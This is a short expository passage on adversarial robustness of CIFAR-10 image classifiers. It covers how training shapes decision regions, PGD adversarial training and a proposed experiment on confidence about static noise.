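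The geometry of CIFAR-10 cannot explain why one network has 0% robust accuracy on its test set and another has 73.71%. Their decision regions must differ by the definition of robust accuracy, so a full explanation must also include how training produces those regions. The theorem about leftover weights explains this for a simple case, and PGD training can correct the problem by attacking in the unused directions. The data still affect the outcome, as Ding and colleagues found when they changed the images' contrast but kept the training method the same.

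Adversarial training shrinks the regions of wrong classes near photographs, since it has to push them out of the balls, but the shrinkage that Salvatore and colleagues measured far from photographs may be a side effect. A network that changes its answer about a photograph only after a large, coherent change probably needs a similar change before it becomes confident about static. One could test this by training a network to be unsure about static, without attacking any photographs, and then measuring its robust accuracy. Robust accuracy should rise if large regions far from the data cause vulnerability, and stay near zero if only the regions next to photographs matter.
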